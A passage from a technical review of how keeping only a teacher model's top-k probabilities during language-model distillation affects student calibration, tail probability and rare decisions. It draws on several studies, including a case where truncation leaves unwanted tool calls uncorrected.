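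The size of the error is also plausible. Khanbayov and Kurban measured how much of several open teachers' probability falls outside their top 64 tokens, and the averages run from 2.8 percent for Qwen3-4B to 6.4 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and 15 percent for Gemma-3-4B. Anshumann's student with 57 tokens had an ECE of 2.0 percent. The formula implies an ECE below the average tail mass, because tails are heaviest where no single token dominates, and rescaling raises the top token's probability less there. This is only a rough check, since the teachers differ.

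Varying the number of tokens kept at each position gave somewhat better calibration than fixing it. When Anshumann and colleagues kept enough tokens to cover 98 percent of the teacher's probability, up to 100, they stored an average of 50 per position and got an ECE of 1.7 percent. Keeping a fixed 50 tokens per position gave 2.2 percent.

### How small a gap means anything

The text-only student has an ECE of 1.2 percent in this table. In a later table, a text-only student with the same loss (2.81) and benchmark average (40.4) has an ECE of 0.4 percent. The paper reports no spread across repeated runs, so it is unclear whether the two figures come from different training runs or different ways of measuring. Either way, a gap of 0.8 points can appear without a change in the training method.

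That is larger than the gap between k = 100 and the full vocabulary (1.1 against 0.7), and k = 300 was worse than k = 100. The results therefore establish serious miscalibration at k = 3 to 25 and probably some at 50. They can't show whether truncating at k = 100 harms calibration slightly or not at all.

### The same test at ten times the size

The second experiment trained 3-billion-parameter students on 100 billion tokens, with Llama-3-8B as the teacher. The zero-shot column below averages the students' scores on tests of reading and common sense before any instruction tuning. For the last column, Anshumann and colleagues tuned each student to follow instructions and had a much larger model grade its answers.

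| Student learned from | Loss | ECE (%) | Zero-shot average | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2.37 | 0.3 | 55.6 | 60.2 |
| Top 12 | 2.50 | 4.7 | 56.6 | 58.0 |
| Top 50 | 2.40 | 1.8 | 57.1 | 60.6 |
| About 12 sampled tokens | 2.35 | 0.2 | 57.5 | 65.6 |
| Full vocabulary | 2.34 | 0.2 | 57.5 | 62.2 |

The ECE at k = 12 is 4.7 percent in both experiments, even though one used a student ten times as large and ten times as much training text.

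The top-12 student beat the text-only student on the zero-shot tests, despite an ECE about fifteen times as high and a clearly worse loss. After instruction tuning, its lead on the same tests grew, to 57.7 against 54.5. A developer who looked only at these benchmarks would have picked the overconfident model. The top-12 student had learned from its teacher to make better first choices. In speculative decoding, where the small model drafts text and the large one accepts or rejects each token, the teacher accepted 73.0 percent of the top-12 student's tokens and 71.1 percent of the text-only student's.

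On the graded answers the order reversed, and the top-12 student came last. The sampled-token student beat the full-vocabulary student by 3.4 points, even though the two losses have the same average gradient. Anshumann and colleagues suspect that the noise in sampling helps. If equivalent targets can produce a gap that large, the top-12 student's 2.2-point deficit is weak evidence that overconfidence hurts answers that are sampled rather than chosen from a list. The paper reports no ECE after instruction tuning, so it is unknown whether the overconfidence survives that stage.

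### What the repairs recovered

The previous section described several ways to handle the missing probability. Anshumann and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter students with each of them:

| Target | Loss | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50, no repair | 2.80 | 2.2 |
| Top 50, missing mass spread evenly over the vocabulary | 2.85 | 0.4 |
| Top 50, missing mass in one tail bucket | 2.77 | 0.4 |
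| Top 50, missing mass given to the true next token | 2.76 | 1.3 |
| About 12 distinct sampled tokens | 2.75 | 0.8 |
| Full vocabulary | 2.75 | 0.7 |

Spreading the discarded probability evenly fixed ECE but made the model worse, with a higher loss than no repair. In the cleaning-products example, the discarded 10 percent would be split equally among 100,000 tokens. "Sorry" would then have a target of about one in a million instead of 4 percent, the same as word fragments that make no sense in the sentence. ECE looks excellent because the top token's probability is right again.

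The bucket got the same ECE with a much better loss, but it sets only the tail's total probability and still fell short of full distillation. Anshumann and colleagues concluded from this gap that a student needs explicit targets for the individual tail tokens.

Giving the missing mass to the true next token gave a good loss but left some overconfidence, with an ECE of 7.1 percent at k = 1, 4.4 percent at k = 5 and 2.3 percent at k = 20. The true next token is often the top token, which then receives the missing mass on top of its own probability. If the teacher gives "The" a probability of 0.60 and "The" is the true next token 60 percent of the time, its average target at k = 1 is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84.

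With random sampling, the student's expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.0 percent with an average of only 2.4 distinct tokens per position, and it stayed between 0.8 and 1.1 percent with up to 57. In a longer run on 100 billion training tokens, ECE was 0.3 percent with random sampling and 0.4 percent with the full vocabulary.

A comparison of gradients shows why. For one batch, Anshumann and colleagues computed the full-distillation gradient for a 300-million-parameter model and compared it with the gradient from each approximation. Keeping only the teacher's top 12 tokens gave a gradient that was 58 degrees off and 2.4 times too long. Keeping the top 300 still left it 30 degrees off. Sampling 12 tokens instead gave a gradient that was 4 degrees off and the right length.

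These results bear on current practice, because the 2026 recipes of Ryskulov and colleagues and *Let the Data Decide* still use the unrepaired loss.

### Training on the top token alone

Busbridge and colleagues tested the most extreme truncation, which keeps only one token, on 198-million-parameter students whose teachers had an ECE between 0.4 and 0.6 percent. They first trained on about 4 billion tokens and then repeated the experiment with far more, which the paper gives as 128 billion in one place and 512 billion in another.

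With more training, students that learned from the teacher's full distribution became better calibrated against the data, while those that learned from only its top tokens became more overconfident. Larger teachers reduced this overconfidence, presumably because a stronger teacher's first choice is right more often, but did not eliminate it.

Busbridge and colleagues compared students trained with full distillation to their teachers instead of to the data. Students of the larger teachers were less confident than their teachers at positions where the student's confidence was low. They suggest that the students had not properly learned the low-probability outcomes. A small student may therefore lose some of its teacher's rare behaviour without any truncation, so a test of truncation should compare the truncated student with a full-vocabulary student as well as with the teacher.

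They reported validation loss, but not calibration, for cuts that people might use in practice. Keeping 128 of 32,168 probabilities raised the student's loss by 0.11 nats, and keeping the smallest set that covers 90 percent of the probability raised it by 0.13. Adding a cross-entropy term with a weight of 0.3 brought the k = 128 student to within 0.01 nats of full distillation. They reported ECE only for the two extremes, the top token and the full distribution.

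It is tempting to read the recovered loss as a recovered tail, but the arithmetic doesn't support that. As the previous section showed, a student at the optimum of this mixed loss keeps only 30 percent of each tail token's true probability. Suppose the tail holds 2 percent of the probability. Such a student's loss would be

0.02 × log(1/0.3) − 0.98 × log(1.0143) ≈ 0.010 nats

above that of a perfect copy. An excess of 0.01 nats is therefore compatible with a student that produces every rare opener at less than a third of the right rate. Busbridge and colleagues did not measure this, and their students may have done better, but the loss alone can't rule it out.

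### The case that truncation is harmless or useful

Several groups have truncated heavily and were satisfied with the results. Their strongest argument is that a small student can't reproduce 100,000 probabilities at every position, and that the teacher's ranking of its thousandth choice is mostly noise, so the student should use its limited capacity on the few tokens that matter.

In *BiLD*, Li, Zhou and Song (2024) make this argument for models fine-tuned on specific tasks. They gave Qwen-4B five test instructions and found that the top 8 tokens held between 94.8 and 99.998 percent of the total probability. For the instruction with the lowest share, going from 8 tokens to 1,024 added only 0.3 percentage points, which suggests that the rest is spread thinly over many tokens. Their loss uses two sets of tokens, the teacher's top 8 and the student's top 8. Within each set, it trains the student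 to match the teacher's logit differences between every pair of tokens, so that the student learns the ranking.

They then distilled a 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model into a 3-billion-parameter one and averaged scores over 13 language tasks. Their loss scored 71.85, full-vocabulary KL scored 71.21, and top-k KL without the ranking term scored 70.57. This suggests that truncation alone lowered the score slightly and that the ranking term produced the gain over full-vocabulary KL.

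Even that difference comes entirely from one pronoun-resolution test, where plain top-k KL scored 9.6 points below full KL. Averaged over the other twelve tasks, top-k was ahead by 0.1 points. Truncation therefore looks harmless to task accuracy here, but these scores don't measure how sure the student was of its answers.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested the noise explanation directly. They predicted in advance that the less consistently a teacher ranks its tail tokens, the smaller the best k would be. They then ran experiments on task fine-tuning modelled on Li and colleagues' work, general web text, and tool use. The prediction failed, because in all three settings the student's divergence from the teacher on unseen text fell with every increase in k up to 4,096, though the gains past 1,024 were under 1 percent. This doesn't contradict the BLOOM scores, because a student can move closer to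 its teacher's distribution without answering more questions correctly.

Ryskulov and colleagues found that a 3.2-billion-parameter student had almost the same training-loss curve with a cache of the teacher's top 100 probabilities as with the full distribution. But according to their appendix, these profiling runs lasted 15 iterations, and the first 10 were a learning-rate warm-up. That is enough to measure memory and speed but far too short for a bias to build up.

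The two losses would also look alike on the same student. They differ only by the discarded tokens' contribution, Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i). If those tokens hold 0.5 percent of the teacher's probability and the student gives each of them half the probability the teacher does, the difference is about 0.003 nats, too small to see on a training curve. Ryskulov and colleagues report benchmark accuracy for their students, including about 60 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but they do not compare truncated and full distillation on those benchmarks or measure calibration.

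Khanbayov and Kurban list Peng, Lv and colleagues' *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2025) among the studies that found truncation harmless or beneficial. They describe its cache as the top 100 tokens after a cut at 95 percent of the probability. Anshumann and colleagues say that distillation in this study helped the larger students but lowered the performance of the smaller ones, and they suspect the cut caused the drop. Both descriptions concern performance, and neither mentions a calibration result.

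*FIRST* (2024), by Shum and colleagues, focuses on calibration. They store only the teacher's top 5 probabilities and soften them before the student learns from them. Moving a fixed amount of probability from the top token to the others could put the second choice ahead of the first, so they preferred dividing the logits by a temperature, which keeps the order. They measured the student's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions, and found that a developer can correct it even after heavy truncation.

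Shum and colleagues think the step corrects overconfidence caused by fine-tuning the teacher. Anshumann and colleagues, whose own teachers were well calibrated and had no instruction tuning, instead attribute the same students' overconfidence to truncation. Both causes could operate at once, and *FIRST* has no full-vocabulary student or range of k that would separate their effects.

Either way, a temperature can't restore the tail that truncation removed. In the cleaning-products example with k = 3, the rescaled target for "The" is 0.667. A temperature of about 1.27 corrects this top-token confidence to the teacher's 0.60. The probability removed from "The" goes to "You" and "It", which rise to 0.25 and 0.15, while "Perhaps" and "Sorry" remain at zero.

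### Short runs in which both models are renormalised

Most of the experiments so far truncated the teacher's distribution but kept the student's full softmax. Khanbayov and Kurban truncated and renormalised both distributions, which should leave the student's tail mass free to rise or fall. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on the top 256 probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B for 500 steps, or about a million tokens, and repeated each run with six random seeds. The teacher's tail mass was 0.022.

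| Loss | Student's tail mass at start | After training on top 256 | After training on full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.050 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| Distillation plus cross-entropy | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.047 |

Without the cross-entropy term, the top-256 student was still moving away from its teacher when training stopped. With the term, the gap between the top-256 and full-vocabulary students was about a quarter as large. Their final ECEs with the term were 1.9 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. Khanbayov and Kurban don't say whether the students were over- or underconfident, and they give no ECE for the runs without the term.

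The tail grew here, whereas the loss that Anshumann and colleagues tested would shrink it. The tokens that gained probability were mainly beginnings of words, such as "re", "pre" and "un". These fragments are common enough to matter at many positions but seldom rank first, so they often fall just outside the top 256. None of the tokens listed resembles a hedge or a refusal, so the larger tail does not seem to reflect more caution.

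The drift was far larger for smaller k. Without cross-entropy, the final difference between the student's and teacher's tail mass was 0.279 at k = 16, 0.143 at 64, 0.057 at 256 and 0.005 at 4,096. Part of that decline occurs simply because a larger k leaves less of the teacher's probability to discard.

Student size affected fidelity to the teacher more than k did. At k = 64, distilling Qwen3-8B into a 1.7-billion-parameter student gave a KL divergence of 0.430 on unseen text, compared with 0.825 for a 0.6-billion-parameter student. Raising k to 1,024 for the smaller student, which takes sixteen times the storage, reduced its divergence only to 0.731. These results are for average divergence over 150 training steps. They may not hold for a particular rare token, because even a larger student can't learn a token that its targets never include.

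In some runs, truncation gave a lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) than the full vocabulary. With Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher and a 0.6-billion-parameter student, perplexity was 18.34 with the teacher's top 1,024 probabilities and 18.62 with the full vocabulary. With Qwen3-4B and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, it was 13.75 and 13.88. Truncation did better on all six seeds in both cases. With Gemma-3-4B as the teacher, truncation did worse by a wider margin, with a perplexity of 15.42 for the top 1,024 and 14.28 for a stored hidden state that reproduces the full distribution. The full distribution also did slightly better with two other teachers.

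The Qwen3 teachers' tails held very little probability, which explains why truncating them did so little harm, but not why it helped. Khanbayov and Kurban do not resolve this question. The runs lasted only 500 steps, so the truncated students may just have learned faster at first.

### What each measure can detect

Perplexity is sensitive to the tail because it rises when the true next token is one the student has nearly ruled out, but it averages over every position. Suppose a refusal opener is the true next token at one position in 100,000, and truncation divides the student's probability for it by 100. The average loss rises by log(100)/100,000, or about 0.00005 nats, which is less than 1/2,000 of the increase that Busbridge and colleagues found at k = 128. On ordinary web text, where assistants' refusals rarely appear, the effect could be zero.

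Benchmark scores are even less sensitive. In a typical multiple-choice test, the student picks the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, and rescaling the leading tokens rarely changes which answer that is. This is how a student with an ECE of 4.7 percent could outscore one with an ECE of 0.3 percent. Such tests also give no credit for declining to answer, so a student that had lost the ability to decline would score the same.

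Top-token ECE detects the overconfidence that benchmarks miss, and it can also detect errors that perplexity misses. In the 8B-to-3B experiment, Anshumann and colleagues trained another student on sampled tokens, with a small cross-entropy term and a higher learning rate for difficult tokens. It had the lowest loss, 2.32, but its ECE was 1.7 percent because it was underconfident. Busbridge and colleagues note that the measure's main limitation is that it ignores every prediction except the first choice. The student whose missing probability was spread evenly over 100,000 tokens had an ECE of 0.4 percent, better than the student trained on the teacher's full distribution.

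The graded answers in Anshumann and colleagues' second experiment come closest to what a user would see. The researchers sampled five answers to each instruction at a temperature of 1, so uncommon openings could appear. The grader scored overall quality from 1 to 10, so the scores don't distinguish a student that hedged less from one that wrote worse.

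## Training runs in which the student learns from its own text

The experiments so far used training text that was fixed in advance. If the student gave too much probability to an odd word, it did not have to continue from that word, because the text at the next position still came from the same web page. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, so its errors affect which positions it trains on next.

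### How errors feed back into training

Suppose a student gives 2 percent of its probability to tokens outside the teacher's top 16. The recipe uses reverse KL and renormalises both models over those 16 tokens, a common choice for on-policy training. In a 4,000-token solution to a maths problem, the student samples about 80 tail tokens. Each one can start the following sequence:

1. The loss has no gradient on the token's logit, so training doesn't directly discourage it. Full-vocabulary reverse KL would lower the logit if the student used the token far more than the teacher.
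2. The token becomes part of the text. The teacher now has to continue a passage it would rarely have written, and its probabilities tend to spread out.
3. A flatter teacher distribution has more probability outside its top 16, so the retained set covers less of what the teacher would do.
4. The teacher's preferences among the retained tokens are weaker too. The student gets less correction and samples more tail tokens in later batches.

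These recipes also lack the cross-entropy term that reduced the drift on fixed text, because the only next token available to train on is the one the student picked.

The second step happens even without truncation. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter student started solving problems from AIME, an American maths contest, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finished them. According to the paper's fitted curve, the teacher's accuracy fell from about 75 percent after short student openings to about 41 percent after long ones. After on-policy training, the figure for long openings was 23 percent. The teacher stayed much more confident when it continued its own text. So truncation doesn't start this feedback, but it can remove the part of the loss that would limit it.

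### Runs in which the tail grew

Huang and Wei looked for this effect in three pairs of models. They trained each student for 300 steps on maths problems, with responses of up to 7,168 tokens, and kept the teacher's top 16 probabilities. When they renormalised both models' probabilities, the student's tail mass and entropy rose in all three pairs, and the teacher's tail mass on the student's text rose too.

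The clearest collapse came from distilling OpenThinker3-7B, a reasoning model, into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tail mass reached about 0.6 for the student and 0.5 for the teacher. The student's entropy reached about 6, which in nats is the uncertainty of an even choice among about 400 tokens. Adding the tail bucket described earlier kept both tail masses near zero and the entropy below 1.5.

The table gives percent accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test unrelated to the training data. In the "sampled token" runs, the teacher scored only the token the student had just written. That loss is noisy, but on average it equals full-vocabulary reverse KL.

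| Student | Test | Renormalised top 16 | Sampled token | Top 16 with tail bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 68.78 | 74.60 | 77.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 23.07 | 74.99 | 76.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 31.30 | 43.45 | 50.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 10.01 | 41.88 | 65.70 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH500 | 81.80 | 82.98 | 83.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ARC-Challenge | 82.48 | 83.91 | 83.59 |

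Guessing on a four-option test gives about 25 percent, so a score of 10 percent probably means that many replies contained no usable answer.

Huang and Wei also plotted accuracy against tail mass for successive checkpoints of the collapsing Qwen2.5 run. As tail mass grew from near 0 to about 0.7, accuracy on MATH500 fell from above 70 percent to below 20. The correlation was −0.91, but this is weak evidence of cause because all the points come from one run, in which many things changed together. The tail bucket provides better evidence because adding it changes only how the loss treats the tail, and it prevented the collapse.

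Different sampling settings could explain much of the gap between the 20 percent in that plot and the 68.78 percent in the table. Huang and Wei sampled at a temperature of 1 for the plot, but used 0.7 for the table and kept only the smallest group of tokens covering 95 percent of the probability. That filter prevents the student from producing many unlikely tokens. If both figures describe the same run, a developer who tests only with such filters could miss most of the damage.

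Huang and Wei didn't train a language model on the full vocabulary, so the sampled-token run serves as the untruncated reference. The correction for sampled tail tokens described earlier makes the bucket loss unbiased. Adding it raised average maths accuracy from 53.62 to 54.39 percent for one pair and from 44.62 to 44.65 percent for another.

The bucket also worked almost as well with k = 2 as with k = 32, at 30.43 and 30.86 percent. With k = 2, everything from the teacher's third choice down goes into the bucket. These results support the bucket as a fix for the collapse, but they don't measure whether the student still hedges or refuses at the right rate.

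### When the effect appears

Huang and Wei's appendix narrows the finding considerably. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, tail mass rose in a 1.7-billion-parameter student but stayed low in an 8-billion-parameter one. In another teacher-student pair, it rose at k = 8, 16, 32 and 64, with larger increases at smaller k. They didn't test k above 64, so where the effect stops is unknown. Raising the maximum response length from 4,096 to 7,168 tokens made the tail grow faster, as one would expect if errors accumulate along the text.

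The tail grew only when the teacher chose the retained tokens. When the student chose them, the tail stayed small, but Huang and Wei measured it as the probability outside the student's own top tokens. Those tokens hold at least as much of the student's probability as any other set of the same size, so the measure starts near zero and could stay there even if the student moved away from the teacher. The student's responses also grew to the 7,168-token limit within 50 steps. Its final maths average was 29.78 percent, slightly below the 30.18 percent with the teacher's tokens.

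The results are far worse without renormalisation. Huang and Wei repeated the OpenThinker3 run with raw probabilities on the top 16 tokens and no bucket. Tail mass passed 90 percent within 50 steps, and accuracy on MATH500 ended at 3.35 percent. This loss is lowest when at least 63 percent of the student's probability is in the tail, as explained in the mathematics section. Feedback between the two models can account for the rise beyond 63 percent, because the student's optimal tail mass increases with the teacher's. When the teacher has 73 percent of its probability in the tail, the student's optimum is 90 percent.

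Liu and colleagues also found that training without renormalisation was unstable and less accurate.

### Damage where the teacher is unsure

Khanbayov and Kurban included a full-vocabulary reference in their on-policy test. They distilled Qwen3-8B into a 0.6-billion-parameter student with forward KL, using either the teacher's top 100 tokens or all of them, and ran each version with six random seeds. They then split positions at the teacher's median entropy and computed the full-vocabulary KL from teacher to student on held-out data.

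| Positions | Top 100 | Full vocabulary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher fairly sure (lower entropy) | 0.451 | 0.418 | 0.033 |
| Teacher less sure (higher entropy) | 4.030 | 0.595 | 3.435 |

The gap was 104 times as large where the teacher was less sure. Its standard deviation across the six seeds was roughly 0.9 nats, but it had the same sign in all of them.

At these positions, the truncated student's forward KL of 4.03 means that it gives the teacher's likely tokens, in the geometric average, about one fifty-sixth of the probability the teacher gives them, so its predictions bear little resemblance to the teacher's. At a forward KL of 0.595, the fraction is a little over half.

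Where the teacher is nearly certain of the next word, the student has little doubt to learn. Hedges, admissions of ignorance and occasional refusals compete with other openings at positions where the teacher's probability is spread out (high entropy), and a fixed k removes the most probability at those positions. If the teacher divided its probability evenly among 1,000 tokens, the top 100 would keep only a tenth of it. Truncation could therefore seriously harm the student's expressions of doubt while leaving most of its text intact. But entropy can also be high because many wordings would work, and Khanbayov and Kurban didn't separate those cases from doubt about the answer.

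Khanbayov and Kurban's result also doesn't show whether the student is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose the teacher gives two words a probability of 0.5 each. One student gives 0.99992 to the first word and 0.00008 to the second. Another gives each word 0.009 and spreads the remaining 98 percent over the rest of the vocabulary. Both have a forward KL of about 4.03, but the first student is extremely overconfident and the second is almost maximally uncertain. The renormalised loss allows the second outcome, which would fit Huang and Wei's runs, but Khanbayov and Kurban report no tail mass, entropy or ECE for this test, and their only ECE figures come from training on fixed text.

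The choice of forward KL also limits how far the result applies. Liu and colleagues found that on-policy training with forward KL collapsed after about 50 steps, with entropy exploding and AIME accuracy falling towards zero, while training with reverse KL stayed stable. Forward KL alone can't explain Khanbayov and Kurban's gap, because their full-vocabulary student also used it and stayed close to its teacher. But their responses were only 256 tokens long, and the gap could be quite different under reverse KL, which most on-policy recipes use.

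In another version, the student chose the 100 tokens. Its KL was 0.422 at the lower-entropy positions and 3.523 at the higher-entropy ones, so it was slightly closer to the teacher but still far from it where the teacher was unsure. This version had no full-vocabulary comparison.

### Studies in which a small k was enough

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) reported much more reassuring results in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Using reverse KL, they compared training on the student's own top k tokens, for k = 1, 4, 16 and 64, with sampled-token training. Averaged over three maths contests, only k = 1 was clearly worse, and raising k above 4 brought almost no gain. However, the training curve for k = 4 dipped late in the run, while those for 16 and 64 stayed smooth.

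Their explanation is that a few shared tokens account for nearly all of the training's effect. In successful runs, the tokens that appeared in both models' top 16 held 97 to 99 percent of each model's probability. Training on those shared tokens alone worked as well as training on the student's full top 16, while training only on the tokens the two models didn't share did much worse. The gap between the two models' entropies also narrowed, which suggests that a student can move closer to its teacher's level of uncertainty under heavy truncation.

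This conflicts less with Huang and Wei's results than it first appears. Li and colleagues' teacher, JustRL-1.5B, is their student after further reinforcement learning, so the two start out very similar. Huang and Wei also found little difference between losses when they tested this pair: all four scored about 86 to 87 percent on MATH500. When they kept that teacher but switched the student to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an earlier ancestor of the original student, renormalised top-k scored 61.7 percent and the bucket 75.2. A small k therefore looks safe for accuracy when the student is already close to its teacher, but risky when the two differ greatly.

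The k = 1 result also seems inconsistent with the renormalised loss that Li and colleagues define. With k = 1, renormalising gives the one remaining token a probability of 1 in both models, so the loss is always zero and the student should not change. Yet their k = 1 run had sharp spikes in entropy and gradient size. They may have used a different calculation for that run, or for the whole comparison, which makes it harder to tell how far the comparison tests renormalisation.

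The remaining 1 to 3 percent of probability also isn't negligible for rare behaviour, since it amounts to roughly 70 to 215 tokens over a 7,168-token response. A study of tool calls shows that a retained set with high coverage can still omit the token that decides what the model does. Because the student chose the set, training could also lose an opener that the teacher ranks second. Li and colleagues' tests were unlikely to detect such a loss, because they scored maths answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a 95 percent cut.

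Letting the student choose also doesn't prevent entropy from rising in long responses. Li and colleagues varied the maximum length from 500 to 15,000 tokens and got the best results at 3,000 and 7,000. At 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable in its later stages. In the 15,000-token runs, high entropy appeared first at the end of the responses and then spread towards the beginning. The teacher was also less helpful late in a response. Letting it take over from the student raised accuracy by 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens but by only 2 after 16,000. Without a full-vocabulary run of the same length, it is unclear whether truncation contributed to the rise in entropy.

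Liu and colleagues combined the student's top 10 tokens with the teacher's and renormalised the probabilities over the union, so the comparison always included the teacher's most probable tokens. Average accuracy over six maths and coding tests was lower than with sampled tokens, at 29.90 against 31.57 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter student and 44.64 against 45.78 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one.

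Most of the smaller student's deficit came from the coding test, where it scored 26.0 percent against 34.6. On the five maths contests it averaged 30.7 against 31.0. The coding student had a larger teacher and started from only 10 percent, so Huang and Wei's condition about a wide gap between the models might explain the difference. This is a guess, because there was only one coding pair.

Khanbayov and Kurban tried the same union rule in their fixed-text setup. It reduced the drift but left a lot of it. The student's tail mass ended 0.200 away from the teacher's, compared with 0.327 when the teacher alone chose 10 tokens.

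### Overconfidence that comes from reverse KL

Many people would expect on-policy distillation to make a student too sure of itself, which is the opposite of what Huang and Wei saw. The expectation is reasonable, but the cause is usually the direction of the KL, and it operates without any truncation. The gradient of full-vocabulary reverse KL is

∂L/∂z_j = q_j [log(q_j/p_j) − L]

where L is the reverse KL at that position. If the student already gives token j the teacher's probability, the logarithm is zero and the gradient is −q_j L. That is negative whenever the two models disagree about any other token, so training raises a logit that was already right. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, identify this upward push on the target token and argue that it makes the student's output less diverse. They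 propose a loss that removes it and gives the other tokens more weight.

In the cleaning-products example, suppose the student matches the teacher except that it swaps the probabilities of "You" (0.20) and "It" (0.10). The reverse KL is 0.069, so the gradient on "The" is −0.042, and the next step raises its probability above 0.60. The gradient on "Sorry" is only a fifteenth as large, too small to keep its probability from falling below the correct 0.04. Under forward KL, both gradients would be zero. The effect disappears once the student matches the teacher everywhere, but a small student may never do so.

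Zucchet and Linderman tested forward and reverse KL on both teacher-written and student-written text. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both kinds of text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but the effect of KL direction was two to three times as large. So when on-policy distillation produces a low-entropy student, reverse KL is a more likely cause than the student's own text, and a larger k wouldn't remove that cause. A teacher that sees the answer in advance can also make a student overconfident, whatever the value of k.

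Excess probability in the tail is a different failure from overconfidence. Huang and Wei's collapsed student gave the teacher's top 16 tokens only about 40 percent of its probability, so it typically gave the leading word too little. Neither this extra uncertainty nor the word fragments in the tail on fixed text reflect caution. A developer can hide the excess by sampling at a lower temperature or cutting off improbable tokens, but both methods also remove rare hedges and refusals that the student learned correctly.

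Reverse KL lowers entropy while renormalising over a teacher-chosen set can raise it, so the two effects can also cancel, leaving a student with its teacher's average entropy but the wrong probabilities almost everywhere. Even a perfect match in entropy wouldn't establish calibration. Two students can have the same entropy and 90 percent confidence in their answers, while one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. For their on-policy runs, Huang and Wei, Khanbayov and Kurban, Li and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues each reported some of accuracy, entropy, tail mass and KL, but none reported ECE.

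## A controlled case in which truncation removes a rare decision

The runs described so far measured averages over thousands of positions, which a single missing token hardly changes. In *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) instead followed one token, which opens a tool call (a request that a model sends to outside software, for example to change a customer's booking). They checked whether the token survived truncation, measured what the student did without it, and then put it back. A tool call is neither a hedge nor a refusal, but this study seems to be the closest to a controlled test of truncation on a decision the teacher almost never makes.

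### Two teachers and one token

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-9B as teachers. They trained the tool teacher only on examples where the right next step was a tool call, and the response teacher only on examples where it was an ordinary reply. A third copy became the student. A label on each training example determined which teacher scored it, but the student never saw the label, so it had to learn from the conversation when to call a tool and when to reply.

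The student wrote about 80 percent of the training text. At each position the teacher returned its top 32 probabilities, and the recipe renormalised both models' probabilities over those tokens. The loss was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's distribution with the average of the two. As with renormalised KL, a token outside the teacher's top 32 gets no gradient on its own logit.

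After training, the student made 91.5 percent of the needed tool calls in held-out customer-service conversations, up from 68.5 percent for the original model. It also called a tool in 14.2 percent of the conversations where it should have replied, up from 7.2 percent. In one of these, a customer wanted to add a checked bag and believed it was free. The student immediately called the baggage-update tool instead of explaining the allowance and asking the customer to confirm.

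Every tool call in Qwen's format starts with the same special token. On 500 prompts that needed an ordinary reply, the response teacher gave this token an average probability of about one in 16 million, while the trained students gave it about 16 percent. Full-vocabulary distillation would push the token's logit down strongly at such positions. The table shows how much of that push remains at the first word of the reply.

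| Tokens kept | Teacher probability kept | Prompts where the set includes the tool-call token | Downward push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's top 32 | 99.990% | 0.4% | 0.000002 |
| Teacher's top 64 | 99.996% | 4.6% | 0.0017 |
| Teacher's top 128 | 99.998% | 22.6% | 0.0092 |
| Teacher's top 256 | 99.999% | 52.2% | 0.0218 |
| Teacher's top 32 plus student's top 32 | 99.991% | 100% | 0.0407 |
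| Full vocabulary | 100% | 100% | 0.0407 |

The student's error depends on both models, but the retained mass in the second column depends only on the teacher, so a high value at 32 tokens does not show that 32 tokens are enough. The response teacher correctly gives the token almost no probability, so the token drops out of the list and the student's overestimate goes uncorrected.

Retained mass is also misleading when the teacher does use the missing token. Suppose a teacher begins one reply in 200 with a refusal, and truncation removes every token that opens a refusal but nothing at later positions. Retained mass averaged over a 200-token reply is then 99.9975 percent, even though the retained set never includes the start of a refusal.

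On prompts that needed a call, the tool teacher always ranked the token first, so it stayed in the set. Even there, the upward push was only about a seventeenth of its full-vocabulary strength (0.0012 against 0.0202), probably because the student's mistakes on these prompts are ordinary opening words, which the tool teacher ranks very low. The two models' top-32 lists shared only about six tokens. Training therefore pushed the token up weakly on one half of the data and hardly pushed it down on the other half, where the full loss would have pushed twice as hard.

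### Putting the token back

These gradients come from students that had already finished training, so they don't prove that the missing token caused the unwanted calls. To test that, Shen and colleagues retrained the student, adding the token to the retained set with the response teacher's exact value whenever it was not in the top 32. They trained every version below with three random seeds. The last column is the share of 800 longer tasks in which the student made all the right calls and no others.

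| Training | Unwanted calls (%) | Needed calls made (%) | Whole tasks right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's top 32 | 14.2 | 91.5 | 7.0 |
| Token restored at the first position | 13.5 | 91.5 | 5.8 |
| Token restored at every position | 3.7 | 79.1 | 3.4 |
| Another rare token added at every position | 13.3 | 90.4 | 4.9 |
| Same push, sent to another token | 11.7 | 86.9 | 5.2 |
| Direct penalty on the tool-call token | 12.9 | 90.4 | 5.0 |
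| Student's top 32 added to the teacher's | 7.4 | 87.0 | 4.1 |

Restoring the token at the first position had the effect expected from the gradients, but only at that position. Replies that opened with an unwanted call fell from 13.4 to 3.1 percent, while those that made one after some ordinary text rose from 0.8 to 10.4 percent, so the total hardly changed. The student had learned not to start with a call, but it still made calls after writing a few words.

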